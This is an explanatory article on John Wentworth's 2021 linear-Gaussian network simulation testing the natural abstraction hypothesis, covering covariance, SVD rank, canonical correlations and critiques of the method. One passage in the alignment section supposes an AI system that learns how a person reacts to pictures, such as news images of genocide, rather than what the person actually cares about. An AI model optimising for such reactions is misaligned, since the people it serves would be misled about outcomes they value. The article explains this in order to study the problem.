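# John Wentworth's "Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation" (2021)

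## The question the calculation was meant to answer

In April 2021 John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), simulated a random network of 50,000 noisy variables. *Computing Natural Abstractions* reports his measurement of how much of the information in one small region of the network was relevant to another region far away. For a region of roughly 110 variables, about three numbers were probably enough to summarize everything relevant to the distant region. When he picked a different distant region, two of the three numbers were nearly the same.

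The simulation was an early step in a project that Wentworth had announced nine days before, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. In this work, abstracting a thing means keeping the information about it that matters elsewhere and dropping the rest. Wentworth had used the example of a street map of New York in *What is Abstraction?* (2019). The map leaves out the potholes, water mains and building facades, but a reader can still use it to answer most questions about distance and routes correctly.

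### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions (separate numbers) than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car". The third, convergence, is that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn and use roughly the same summaries.

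Wentworth proposed a type of experiment for each claim. For abstractability, he suggested running a fairly detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and checking whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. For human-compatibility, he suggested running the same sort of simulation and checking whether a person can recognize the resulting summaries. For convergence, he suggested training a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then looking for those abstractions inside the trained system. He considered convergence the most mathematical of the claims and one to prove theorems about, though he admitted that he did not yet know exactly what the theorems should be.

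Wentworth ultimately hoped to build what he called a thermometer for abstractions, a standard tool that would find the abstractions in a given environment and present them in a readable form. Researchers could then apply it to the real world and see whether it found recognizable human concepts. This required a practical way to calculate which information travels, and the April calculation was a first attempt at one. It examined abstractability in a world of random numbers rather than simulated matter.

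Wentworth's main argument for abstractability came from the success of science. Countless things could affect the speed of a sled on a hill, from the weather to the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets consistent speeds. In slides for a talk, Wentworth went further and said that something like this has to hold fairly often for science to work the way it does. The argument has some force, but the sciences people have managed to build are the ones where a handful of variables was enough, so they are a poor sample of "most physical systems". Abstractability also has no agreed threshold for how small a summary must be. One reader who later reviewed the project announcement complained that it left unclear what would count as success or failure.

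### What survives at a distance

The standard example is a gas in a sealed, insulated box. Suppose someone knows the position and velocity of every molecule almost exactly at noon. Each collision magnifies the small errors in that knowledge, because a slightly wrong position before the collision means a more seriously wrong direction after it. The noon description soon becomes useless for finding any particular molecule. But the volume of the box, the number of molecules and their total energy stay constant, so anyone who wants to predict the gas at midnight needs only those three numbers from the noon description. Temperature, density and pressure would work equally well, as Wentworth noted in *The Telephone Theorem*, a post from August 2021, because they contain the same information.

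"Far away" in this example means far in the future, but it can also mean far away in space. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth pointed out that an astronomer calculating the sun's path can treat every other star as a point, because at such distances hardly anything about a star matters except its total mass and center of mass. On a computer chip, the exact voltage in a wire affects things more than a few microns away only through the number it encodes.

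*Public Static*, a more formal write-up from June 2020, turns these examples into a definition. Call the variables in one region X and the variables in a distant region Y. Between them lie many other variables, all noisy, and the noise wipes out most of the detail in X before it can reach Y. A summary f(X) is good enough if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

that is, if someone who knows only the summary makes exactly the same predictions about Y as someone who knows every variable in X. The same condition has to hold for every Y that is not too close to X.

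Wentworth fixes the questions of interest in advance, as questions about whatever is far away. Otherwise, one could call any piece of information an abstraction of anything by declaring that the only questions that matter are the ones it answers. He raised this objection against his own first attempt at a definition.

However, the summary a distant observer needs can depend on the observer's direction. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host Daniel Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Distant observers in the two beams would need quite different summaries of the house. Wentworth agreed that the abstraction can depend on the direction, and added that one can instead look for information that a large patch of the world shares. The example explains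 why he compared two distant regions in the 2021 simulation, since a small summary that changed completely with each vantage point would be a poor candidate for a concept that many minds share.

The gas also gives some reason to expect convergence. Collisions would magnify the errors of a vastly more intelligent predictor too. Wentworth argued in a later post, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, that such a predictor would also track conserved quantities such as the energy and stay as uncertain as possible about everything else.

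### Why this mattered for AI alignment

People care about trees, cars and other people, but rarely about molecules as such. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that this makes human values hard to convey to a machine. People infer the things they value from their senses, within their own models of the world, and an AI system has a different model containing different inferred things. Before such a system can serve human values, we need a way to specify which parts of its model, or of the physical world, correspond to "tree" and "person".

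Wentworth gives the example of an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in an obscure country. If the pictures barely show it, the person ranks that world about the same as a peaceful one. If a few pictures do show mass graves, probably taken from news broadcasts, the person ranks those pictures low, and the system may conclude that people dislike genocides that make the news. It would then have learned how the person reacts to pictures, when the person cares about whether the killing happens. Some things people care about, such as the happiness of ghosts, may have no counterpart in the world at all.

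If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, an AI system that learned from the same world as humans would already have something close to the human concept of a tree, and researchers with the right mathematics could hope to find it inside the network. If concepts don't converge in this way, a system could predict the world extremely well in terms that match nothing people care about, and someone would have to build the translation into human concepts by hand.

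Wentworth's favorite evidence that concepts are not arbitrary comes from infants. If a picture is a string of a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all such pictures into "apple" and "not apple", so a learner that started with no expectations would need around 2^1,000,000 labeled pictures to settle on the right one. A baby needs only one or two, he told the AXRP podcast. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about what sort of thing gets a word. Evidence is still needed on whether those expectations come from the structure of the physical world. If they do, machines might well end up with them too.

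### Networks, covariance and rank

The simulated world was a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows between some of them and no path of arrows that leads back to its start. The variables that send arrows into a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its parents. Multiplying these probabilities across all the variables gives the probability of a complete state of the network. In a chain A → B → C, A can affect C only through B.

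A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once someone knows the values in the blanket, learning about the inside doesn't help them predict the outside any better. In the chain, B is a blanket between A and C. A physical example is a box that someone closes and later opens. The contents can interact with the rest of the world only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened. Wentworth later used nested blankets to define "far away" in a network that has no built-in measure of distance. A blanket is already a kind of summary, since everything that gets out has to pass through it. Abstractability is interesting only if the summary is much smaller than the blanket.

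The covariance of two variables is the product of their deviations from their averages, averaged over many cases. It is positive if the variables tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Correlation is covariance adjusted for scale. The covariances between two regions of a network form a table called the cross-covariance matrix, with a row for every variable in one region and a column for every variable in the other.

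The rank of a table is the number of basic patterns needed to build all its rows by scaling and adding. Suppose one region has three variables and the other has two, and the rows of the table are (2, 4), (1, 2) and (3, 6). Every row is a multiple of (1, 2), so the rank is 1. This means the two regions have only one thing in common, even though the table has six entries.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a table into such patterns. Each pattern consists of a set of weights on the variables of one region, a matching set on the variables of the other, and a singular value that measures the pattern's strength. The small table above has a single pattern, with weights in the proportions 2 : 1 : 3 on one side and 1 : 2 on the other, and a singular value of about 8.4. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Changing the 6 to a 7 raises the rank from 1 to 2, which makes the change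 look large, but the singular values are then about 9.1 and 0.25, so the second pattern is very faint.

### Why Wentworth began with a linear model

In principle, a summary can be computed directly from its definition by working out what every possible state of region X implies about region Y, then grouping the states that imply the same probabilities. The summary of a state is the name of its group. This method is impractical for all but small networks, because a region of 110 yes-or-no variables has about 10^33 states, and working out what even one of them implies can take an enormous amount of computation.

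The variables in between make the calculation hard. As described in *Solving #SAT and Bayesian Inference with Backtracking Search* (Bacchus, Dalmao and Pitassi, 2014), the calculation fixes the known variables at their values, multiplies all the network's rules together, and sums the products over every combination of values the remaining variables could take. Ten remaining yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10^30. For continuous variables, the sums become integrals with one dimension for each source of noise.

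Computer scientists class this problem as #P-complete ("sharp P-complete"), meaning that it is as hard as any problem in #P, a family of counting problems. Counting a puzzle's solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, which is the kind of problem in the better-known class NP, because a count above zero means that a solution exists. Wentworth described the general calculation of natural abstractions as #P-hard.

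Such a label describes the worst case, and many actual networks are much easier to handle. Bacchus and colleagues explain that each rule often involves only a few variables and shares few of them with other rules. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* describes how this helps, since a program eliminating a variable has to work with only the rules that contain it. Wentworth took the worst case as a reason to use approximations from the start.

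Wentworth chose a linear-Gaussian network as the approximation. Each variable in it is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise that follows a bell curve. Weighted sums of bell-curve variables also follow a bell curve, so averages and covariances describe the network completely. Learning the state of region X shifts the expected values for region Y by a weighted sum of what was learned, and the remaining uncertainty is the same size whatever the state of X is. Two states of X therefore imply the same probabilities for Y exactly when they imply the same averages for Y, so there is no need to add up 10^30 combinations. The summary needs as many quantities as the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, which standard matrix software can estimate in well under a second for regions of a hundred variables.

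The linear model also has a physical justification, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The model should therefore be a good approximation for a system that behaves smoothly and has little enough noise to stay within such a stretch. Wentworth recommended picturing a solid object in a heat bath, meaning surroundings at a steady temperature. Thermal noise jostles the small chunks of the solid, and each chunk pulls and pushes elastically on the ones next to it. Solids are also a familiar case of a system with a small summary. A water bottle contains roughly 10^24 particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid.

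The linear model does not fit the gas in the box, because the gas's collisions magnify small errors until no linear approximation holds. Wentworth knew that the model applied only to some systems, and he mainly wanted it as a source of theoretical ideas that would carry over to nonlinear ones.

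## How the summary is computed, and what came out

### Building the network

Each variable in Wentworth's network is a point on a flat surface. He joined the points by a Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of dividing a surface into triangles with the points as corners. Three points form a triangle only if the circle through them has no other point inside it, so the lines mostly join points that are close together, and they never cross. For 50,000 points, there are just under 150,000 lines, or about six neighbors per point.

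Wentworth chose this layout in *Computing Natural Abstractions* because most pairs of points in it are many steps apart, just as most things in physical space are far from each other. Crossing the network takes more than a hundred steps. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, the most common kind of random graph, any two points are equally likely to be joined by a line. With the same number of lines, a typical pair of points would be only about six steps apart.

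To make a Bayesian network, one has to turn each line into an arrow without creating a loop. Wentworth doesn't say how he did this. The simplest method is to number the variables and point every arrow from the lower number to the higher. If the numbering were random, ten variables along a path would come in increasing order only about once in 3.6 million tries, so long paths of arrows would be very rare and most pairs of distant regions would have no covariance. Wentworth found enormous covariances between distant regions, so his numbering probably followed position, perhaps from left to right. The arrows would then all point roughly the same way across the surface.

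Each arrow also needs a weight. Wentworth drew the weights at random from a bell curve with variance 2/3, so a typical weight is about 0.8 in size. He picked this variance to lie between networks where noise wipes out everything and networks where a single pattern swamps the rest. A variable has three parents on average, so the rule for one of them might be

x = 0.9a − 0.4b + 1.1c + noise.

The noise terms are independent and have the same variance. Wentworth doesn't give its value, but it doesn't affect the result. Doubling the variance doubles every covariance in the network without changing the weights in the summaries or the ratios between the singular values.

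The other gaps matter more to anyone who wants to repeat the calculation. Wentworth mentions running a script but doesn't link to it. In his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he calls the calculation a working proof of concept for linear systems, but again provides no code. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), the web page of a summit where he spoke that May, links only to his slides and a recording. Someone repeating the work would have to choose the directions of the arrows and how far apart two neighborhoods must be.

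### From weights to covariances

All 50,000 rules fit into one equation. Let x be the list of variables, ε the list of noise terms, and W a table of weights. The entry in row i and column j of W is the weight on the arrow from variable j to variable i, or zero if there is no such arrow. Then

x = Wx + ε.

Moving Wx to the left gives (I − W)x = ε, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Solving for x gives

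x = (I − W)⁻¹ε.

The inverse (I − W)⁻¹ equals I + W + W² + W³ + …. W contains the effects that travel along one arrow, W² the effects that travel along two arrows in a row, and so on. The sum ends because a network without loops has a longest path. Entry (i, j) of the inverse is therefore the total effect that one unit of noise at variable j has on variable i. To find it by hand, one would multiply the weights along each path from j to i and add up the results.

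Once these effects are known, the covariances follow. If every noise term has variance 1, the table of covariances for the whole network is

Σ = (I − W)⁻¹(I − W)⁻ᵀ,

where the second factor is the first with its rows and columns swapped.

This is a standard result. *Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) states a version that allows a different noise variance for each variable. It also explains how to compute a covariance from the graph using treks. A trek between two variables is a pair of directed paths that start from the same place, one ending at each variable. Each trek contributes the product of the weights along both paths and the noise variance at the starting point, and the covariance is the sum of these contributions. One path can have no arrows, which covers the case where one variable affects the other directly or through intermediaries.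 Two regions can also covary when neither affects the other, because noise from a common source reaches both.

The full table Σ would have 2.5 billion entries, but Wentworth needed only the small part that relates one neighborhood to another, called the cross-covariance matrix. A neighborhood is a chosen node and every node within a fixed number of steps of it, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It takes about five or six steps to include 110 variables. For two neighborhoods of 109 and 129 variables, the cross-covariance matrix has 14,061 entries.

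The last step is to apply SVD to this matrix and count the singular values that are too large to ignore. Each of these comes with weights that define one quantity in the summary of the first neighborhood and one in the summary of the second.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose region X contains two independent variables, x1 and x2, each with variance 1. Region Y contains y1 and y2, and a single variable m lies between the regions:

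m = 3x1 + 4x2 + noise

y1 = 2m + noise

y2 = m + noise

The only trek between x1 and y1 runs through m, with weights 3 and 2, so their covariance is 6. The other three covariances work the same way:

| | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| **x1** | 6 | 3 |
| **x2** | 8 | 4 |

The noise in m, y1 and y2 has no effect on these numbers, because it is independent of x1 and x2.

Every entry in the table is the product of a number from the pair (3, 4) and a number from the pair (2, 1), so the rank is 1. SVD scales each set of weights so that their squares add up to 1. This means dividing (3, 4) by 5 and (2, 1) by about 2.236. The singular value makes up for the scaling, so it is 5 × 2.236, or about 11.18. The other singular value is zero. The summary of region X is therefore the single quantity

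0.6x1 + 0.8x2.

We can check that this summary is enough to predict region Y by comparing two cases. If x1 = 4 and x2 = 0, the summary is 2.4 and the expected value of m is 12, so the expected values of y1 and y2 are 24 and 12. If x1 = 0 and x2 = 3, the summary and all three expected values are the same. The two cases differ in another combination, 0.8x1 − 0.6x2, which is 3.2 in the first and −1.8 in the second. This combination has no covariance with y1 or y2, so it doesn't help predict region Y.

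The summary has only one quantity because everything passes through m. Sullivant and colleagues call such a variable a choke point. If every trek between two groups of variables passes through the same variable on its way to the second group, the cross-covariance matrix has rank at most 1, whatever the weights are.

Adding a weak side route, an arrow from x1 straight to y2 with a weight of 0.1, raises the covariance of x1 and y2 from 3 to 3.1 and makes the rank 2. The singular values become about 11.21 and 0.07. An exact summary now needs a second quantity, but the second pattern is about 157 times weaker than the first. A network with many routes between its regions will usually have such faint patterns, so Wentworth had to decide which singular values were large enough to count.

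The example is simpler than the real network because x1 and x2 are independent and equally variable, so SVD gives exactly the right weights. In general, the right weights also depend on the covariances inside region X, but the number of quantities in the summary doesn't change. A 2026 post, *Gaussian Natural Latents*, treats the bell-curve case with canonical correlations, which measure what two regions share after removing differences of scale.

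One commenter on Wentworth's post asked whether the distant region was needed. The commenter guessed that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of variables that vary the most within a single region, would find much the same combinations as SVD. The two methods give different results in the small example. Because x1 and x2 are independent and have the same variance, every combination of them whose squared weights add up to 1 varies equally, so PCA does not single out 0.6x1 + 0.8x2.

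Wentworth replied that PCA should roughly work if the region is large enough to contain several far-apart chunks. Information that travels far inside the region will probably also travel beyond it, and noise wipes out most other information before it reaches the edge. The commenter pointed out that for a small region, PCA would also pick up internal details that never leave it. Neither reported trying this on the 50,000-variable network.

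### Three numbers for 109 variables

Wentworth picked three neighborhoods at random and compared the first with each of the others. The table gives the nine largest singular values from each comparison, each also shown relative to the largest.

| Pattern | Neighborhoods 1 and 2 | Relative size | Neighborhoods 1 and 3 | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 1 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| 2 | 122 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.08 |
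| 3 | 0.19 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,240 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 0.000011 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 0.0000053 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 9 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00059 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Comparing singular values within a column makes more sense than comparing them across columns, because weights can amplify a signal as it passes from variable to variable, and covariances can become enormous in some parts of the network. The far larger singular values in the second comparison are therefore weak evidence of how much information the neighborhoods share.

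The values in both columns fall steeply. Between neighborhoods 1 and 2, the second pattern is about 5,000 times weaker than the first, and the third is more than 600 times weaker than the second. Between neighborhoods 1 and 3, the first two patterns are closer in strength, but the fourth is about 100,000 times weaker than the third.

Wentworth used rounding error to decide how many singular values to count. A computer normally stores numbers to about 16 significant digits, so a singular value around 10⁻¹⁶ of the largest can't be distinguished from zero. He added that calculations such as SVD commonly lose half of this precision, and that he usually trusts results only down to about 10⁻⁸ of the largest value. Three singular values in each comparison meet that standard. Counting everything above the level where rounding error is certain gives seven in the first comparison and eight in the second.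 Wentworth therefore concluded that the summary needed at most seven or eight quantities and probably about three. This count depends on treating the faint patterns as rounding error.

These tiny values also show that Wentworth must have calculated the covariances from the weights. If he had estimated them from many random runs of the network, sampling error would have produced stray patterns far stronger than 10⁻¹⁵ of the largest. The only random steps were therefore drawing the network and picking the neighborhoods.

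A table with 109 rows and 129 columns can have up to 109 nonzero singular values, so predicting the distant neighborhood could have required as many as 109 separate numbers from the first neighborhood. The abstractability claim predicts a much smaller number, such as the three or eight found here.

### The same summary from two vantage points

Neighborhood 1 might need a different summary for each distant region. In the small example, suppose a third region, Z, also gets its information about X through m. Then its summary of X is also 0.6x1 + 0.8x2, whatever the weights between m and Z are. But if Z gets its information through a different variable, n = 4x1 − 3x2 + noise, its summary is 0.8x1 − 0.6x2, the combination that is irrelevant to region Y.

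Wentworth tested this by comparing the weights on neighborhood 1 from the two calculations, one made with neighborhood 2 and the other with neighborhood 3. Each pattern gives a list of 109 weights, one for each variable in neighborhood 1. The two calculations' lists for the first pattern had a correlation of about 0.996, and so did their lists for the second pattern. Two unrelated lists of this length would typically have a correlation within about 0.1 of zero.

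The correlations among the next few patterns were also large, and then they fell to the level of noise. Two of the three summary quantities were therefore useful for predicting both distant neighborhoods, as hypothesized. Predicting both would take about four numbers from neighborhood 1 (the two shared ones and one more for each distant neighborhood) instead of six.

Wentworth used the same singular values a month later in his summit talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The slide comparing the patterns is labeled "1-2 vs 2-3", which would mean the shared neighborhood was the second, not the first. The label may be a slip, or the slide may show a separate comparison, but it is hard to tell without the code.

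### Other runs

All these numbers come from a single run, but Wentworth reported in *Computing Natural Abstractions* that other runs usually gave similar results. Sometimes the summary had two, four or five quantities instead of three, and sometimes more or fewer of them matched between the two distant neighborhoods. He didn't say how many runs he did or how often each result came up.

The method mainly failed when the two randomly chosen neighborhoods overlapped or were very close together, as one should expect. If two neighborhoods share 40 variables, each with some noise of its own, all of that noise is present in both, and a summary needs at least 40 quantities to preserve it. Neighborhoods that are close but don't overlap can have many short paths between them, so little information is lost along the way.

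Wentworth had strongly expected the experiment to work long before he first ran it. He told a commenter that he first ran it two or three weeks before their exchange, and before he announced the project. He had already presented all the ideas in a talk in December 2020.

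## What the numbers do and do not show

### The boundary of a neighborhood

A neighborhood connects to the rest of the network only along its edge, so the variables there hold nearly everything that a distant region could reflect about the neighborhood. These variables are also the same for every distant region. Wentworth therefore checked whether SVD was simply picking out the edge variables.

The neighborhood's boundary is much too large to explain why Wentworth's summaries had only about three quantities. On a regular triangular grid, 127 points lie within six steps of a given point (counting the point itself), and 36 of them form the outer ring. Wentworth's irregular network should have similar proportions. He also enlarged a neighborhood one step at a time around a fixed center. In a typical run, the number of boundary variables grew while the number of summary quantities stayed flat.

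Wentworth described the boundary as a Markov blanket, which isn't quite right for a network with arrows. Suppose a variable inside the ring, a, and a variable outside it, c, both send arrows with positive weights to b, a variable on the ring. If b is high and a is low, c is probably high, so a still gives information about c once b is known. Blocking this dependence takes the two outermost rings, which contain 66 variables on the grid. The true blanket is therefore larger than Wentworth supposed, and the summary is even smaller by comparison.

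In a note to himself under the post, Wentworth guessed that the constant size might follow from some generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which describes when a fixed number of quantities can summarize any amount of random data. A reader thought this was unlikely to hold in two or three dimensions.

### Exact rank and numerical rank

If the size of the summary means the exact rank of the cross-covariance matrix, the reader was probably right. Sullivant and colleagues proved a general rule for this rank, and the choke point described earlier is its simplest case. Each trek between regions X and Y has one path into X and one into Y, so one can cut every trek by blocking some variables on the paths into X and some on the paths into Y. The rank is at most the smallest number of blocks needed to cut every trek, and it equals that number for almost all weights. Weights drawn at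 random from a bell curve give equality with probability 1.

The proof counts separate treks between X and Y. The rank is at least k if k treks can join k different variables in X to k different variables in Y without any two meeting on the same side. By Menger's theorem, a standard result about networks, the largest number of such treks equals the smallest number of blocks. The rule doesn't depend on independent noise either. *Nested Covariance Determinants and Restricted Trek Separation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (Drton, Robeva and Weihs, 2018) restates it for networks with correlated noise terms.

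Wentworth didn't count the separate routes in his network, but there are probably far more than three. A neighborhood of 110 variables is about a dozen variables across, and a random triangulation doesn't force everything leaving the neighborhood to pass through just three variables. The exact rank could easily be ten or more, and it should rise as the neighborhood widens.

So the calculation shows that all but a few of the patterns become extremely faint, not that three numbers contain everything relevant to the distant region. Suppose two signals travel along separate chains of variables, and each step keeps 0.9 of the strength of one signal and 0.5 of the other. After 20 steps, 0.12 of the stronger signal remains and about 0.000001 of the weaker. The exact rank is 2 at any distance, but after 63 steps the weaker signal is more than 10¹⁶ times fainter than the stronger and can't be distinguished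 from zero in ordinary computer arithmetic.

The number of patterns depends on a cutoff, and Wentworth's was a rule of thumb. The standard cutoff in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, is the largest singular value multiplied by the number of rows or columns, whichever is larger, and by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. NumPy treats singular values below the result as zero. The cutoff is about 0.00000002 for neighborhoods 1 and 2 and about 0.02 for neighborhoods 1 and 3. With these cutoffs, both matrices have a rank of 7.

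But this cutoff allows only for rounding errors in the SVD itself. Errors from the earlier covariance calculation could be larger. Anyone with the code could find out how many of the fourth through seventh patterns are real by repeating the calculation with 50-digit numbers.

### From covariance to information

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about information, but singular values measure covariance. Recording a variable in millimeters instead of meters makes its covariances with other variables 1,000 times larger without giving an observer any more information.

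Canonical correlations remove this dependence on scale. To find them, one first replaces the variables in each region with combinations that are uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, and then applies SVD to the covariances between the two sets. In symbols, this is the SVD of

Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2),

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the tables of covariances within each region and Σ_XY is the table between them. Each singular value ρ is now a correlation, between 0 and 1, that links one quantity computed from X with one computed from Y.

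For bell-curve variables, these correlations also give the mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Huffmann and Mittelbach (2021), in *On the Distribution of the Information Density of Gaussian Random Vectors*, state the formula:

I(X; Y) = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²),

with one term in the sum for each correlation. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. A correlation of 0.9 contributes about 1.2 bits and a correlation of 0.1 only about 0.007. The number of nonzero correlations equals the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, so exact rank means the same thing on either measure.

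The order of the patterns can change, though. Climate researchers meet this problem when looking for matching patterns in two sets of data, and Tippett, DelSole and colleagues give a small example in *Regression-Based Methods for Finding Coupled Patterns*. One pair of variables has a correlation of 0.8, and a second pair, unrelated to the first, has a correlation of 0.5. If all four variables have variance 1, SVD of the covariances ranks the first pair higher. Once the variance of each variable in the weaker pair exceeds 1.6, SVD ranks that pair higher, although its variables still share only 0.2 bits and those in the other pair share 0.74.

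Canonical correlations would have suited Wentworth's network well, because its variables are exactly Gaussian. Pyne, Joachimi and colleagues (2026) note in *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* that this method keeps as much mutual information as possible only when the data are Gaussian.

Wentworth didn't publish the covariances within each neighborhood, so readers can't work out the canonical correlations. His figures still allow a rough limit for neighborhoods 1 and 2, if each noise term has variance 1, the usual default. Every variable has its own noise, so no combination of them can be nearly constant. With weights of the size he used, any combination whose squared coefficients add up to 1 should have a variance of at least a few hundredths. The fourth singular value is 0.001, so the fourth canonical correlation can be no more than a few hundredths,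 which amounts to about a thousandth of a bit of information. This limit is a better reason than rounding error to think that three numbers are probably enough for this pair.

The same reasoning gives no useful limit for neighborhoods 1 and 3. Wentworth discounted their fourth singular value, 2,240, because the largest is 7.5 × 10¹¹. But if the two quantities that the fourth value links each have a variance of 2,500, their correlation is about 0.9 and they share more than one bit of information. The fifth and sixth values, 14.6 and 2.5, could matter too. A real but weak signal with a covariance of 0.01 would fall below even NumPy's cutoff. When the largest singular value is this large, rounding error can hide information that a distant observer could use, so the count of three is much less secure here.

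### The weights in the summary

Wentworth took the weights for each summary quantity straight from the SVD. As Tippett and colleagues explain, however, the best linear prediction of Y from X also uses the inverse of the covariances within X:

predicted Y = Σ_YX Σ_XX⁻¹ X.

If u is a list of weights that SVD gives for region X, the correct list is therefore Σ_XX⁻¹u.

A case with three variables shows the difference. Let x1 and all the noise terms have variance 1, and let

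x2 = x1 + noise

y = x1 + noise.

Both x1 and x2 have a covariance of 1 with y, so SVD weights them equally and the summary is proportional to x1 + x2. But x2 is only a noisy copy of x1, so it doesn't help predict y once x1 is known. The best prediction of y is 2 when x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, but 0 when x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, even though the sum is 2 in both cases. Multiplying (1, 1) by Σ_XX⁻¹ gives (1, 0), which is x1 alone. The sum keeps about 0.37 bits of information about y, while x1 keeps the full 0.5.

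In *A caveat concerning Singular Value Decomposition* (1995), Newman and Sardeshmukh warned meteorologists about the same problem. They showed that SVD is sure to recover the relationship between two sets of variables only in special cases, such as when the relationship is a pure rotation or reflection, or when the variables in one set are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, as x1 and x2 were in the earlier example with m. They then tried SVD on two descriptions of upper-atmosphere winds that are linked by a known equation. Even the first pair of patterns did not satisfy the equation, and later pairs were generally worse.

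The correction can't change the number of quantities, because Σ_XX is invertible, but it could change how well two summaries agree, which affects Wentworth's comparison of vantage points. Suppose region X has two independent variables, x1 with variance 400 and x2 with variance 1. Two distant regions, Y and Z, depend on x1 + 20x2 and x1 − 20x2 respectively. These two quantities are uncorrelated, so predicting Y and Z requires entirely different information about X. But the covariances of x1 and x2 are in the ratio 20 : 1 with Y and 20 : −1 with Z. SVD takes its weights from these ratios, so the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.995.

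Wentworth's own figure was 0.996. His summaries may well agree, since his neighborhoods are much more complicated than this example and he found the close match for two patterns. But his large covariances suggest that some combinations of variables in neighborhood 1 vary far more than others, and these would tend to dominate the SVD weights whichever distant region he chose. Comparing the corrected weights would be a fairer test of whether the summaries agree.

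PCA, the single-region method a commenter asked about, would be a good control here. If PCA on neighborhood 1 alone gave the same two patterns, their agreement would be little evidence of what reaches distant regions. The commenter guessed that the patterns would be roughly the neighborhood's average activity, followed by the difference between its top and bottom.

### The layout and the strength of the connections

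Wentworth also ran the experiment on Erdős–Rényi graphs, where any two neighborhoods are only a few steps apart. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 quantities, and the summaries for different distant regions matched only some of the time. He had not expected such networks to abstract well, but they did better than he expected. He considers them a poor model of the physical world, where things usually affect each other through whatever lies between them. Purely random graphs also lack the clusters found in social networks and the modules found in biochemical networks.

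A commenter had a different worry about the layout, that with one dimension of space and one of time, streams of information cannot cross without running into each other. Wentworth's network has this limitation because it is flat and its lines never cross. Two streams whose paths cross have to pass through a shared variable, where they mix. This might make summaries smaller than they would be in three dimensions, where streams can pass over and under each other and a region's boundary grows with the square of its radius.

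When asked whether he had tried other numbers of dimensions, Wentworth pointed to his runs on Erdős–Rényi graphs. These graphs fit naturally only into spaces with many dimensions, so he expected a network in three-dimensional space to do at least as well, but he didn't report a run on one.

Very small or very large weights on the arrows would also give a tiny summary, but only because signals would be lost or a single pattern would dominate, which is uninteresting. Wentworth wrote that he set the weights at the boundary between these two cases, and argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere.

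A simple calculation puts his weights above the boundary. A variable has about three parents, and the square of a weight averages 2/3. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the effects of covariance between the parents cancel out on average. This leaves

average variance of a variable = 3 × 2/3 × average variance of its parents + 1.

The average variance therefore roughly doubles with each step, and 40 steps multiply it by about 10¹². By this measure, the boundary would be at a weight variance of 1/3, half of what Wentworth used. Growth at this rate would also explain the enormous covariances between neighborhoods 1 and 3.

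However, a few very strong paths can raise the average while most signals fade. The growth of a typical signal depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which each step multiplies its variance. If a variable's three parents vary independently and by equal amounts, the typical factor is about 1.4. If they vary identically, it is about 0.56. Parents in the actual network presumably fall between these cases, so a weight variance of 2/3 may be close to the boundary for typical signals. Wentworth gave no results for other weights, so his argument that success at the boundary carries over to all other cases is still a conjecture.

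### What a random network cannot test

Even if these questions were settled, the experiment would bear on only one of Wentworth's three claims, abstractability. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out soon afterward that it gives little evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no good concepts for the parts of a randomly generated network. People therefore can't check whether the three summary quantities match concepts they already have.

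Wentworth did not train any predictor or agent on the network. He applied one method from two vantage points, so the experiment did not test whether different kinds of learner converge on the same summary. Such convergence would have been evidence that many minds share it.

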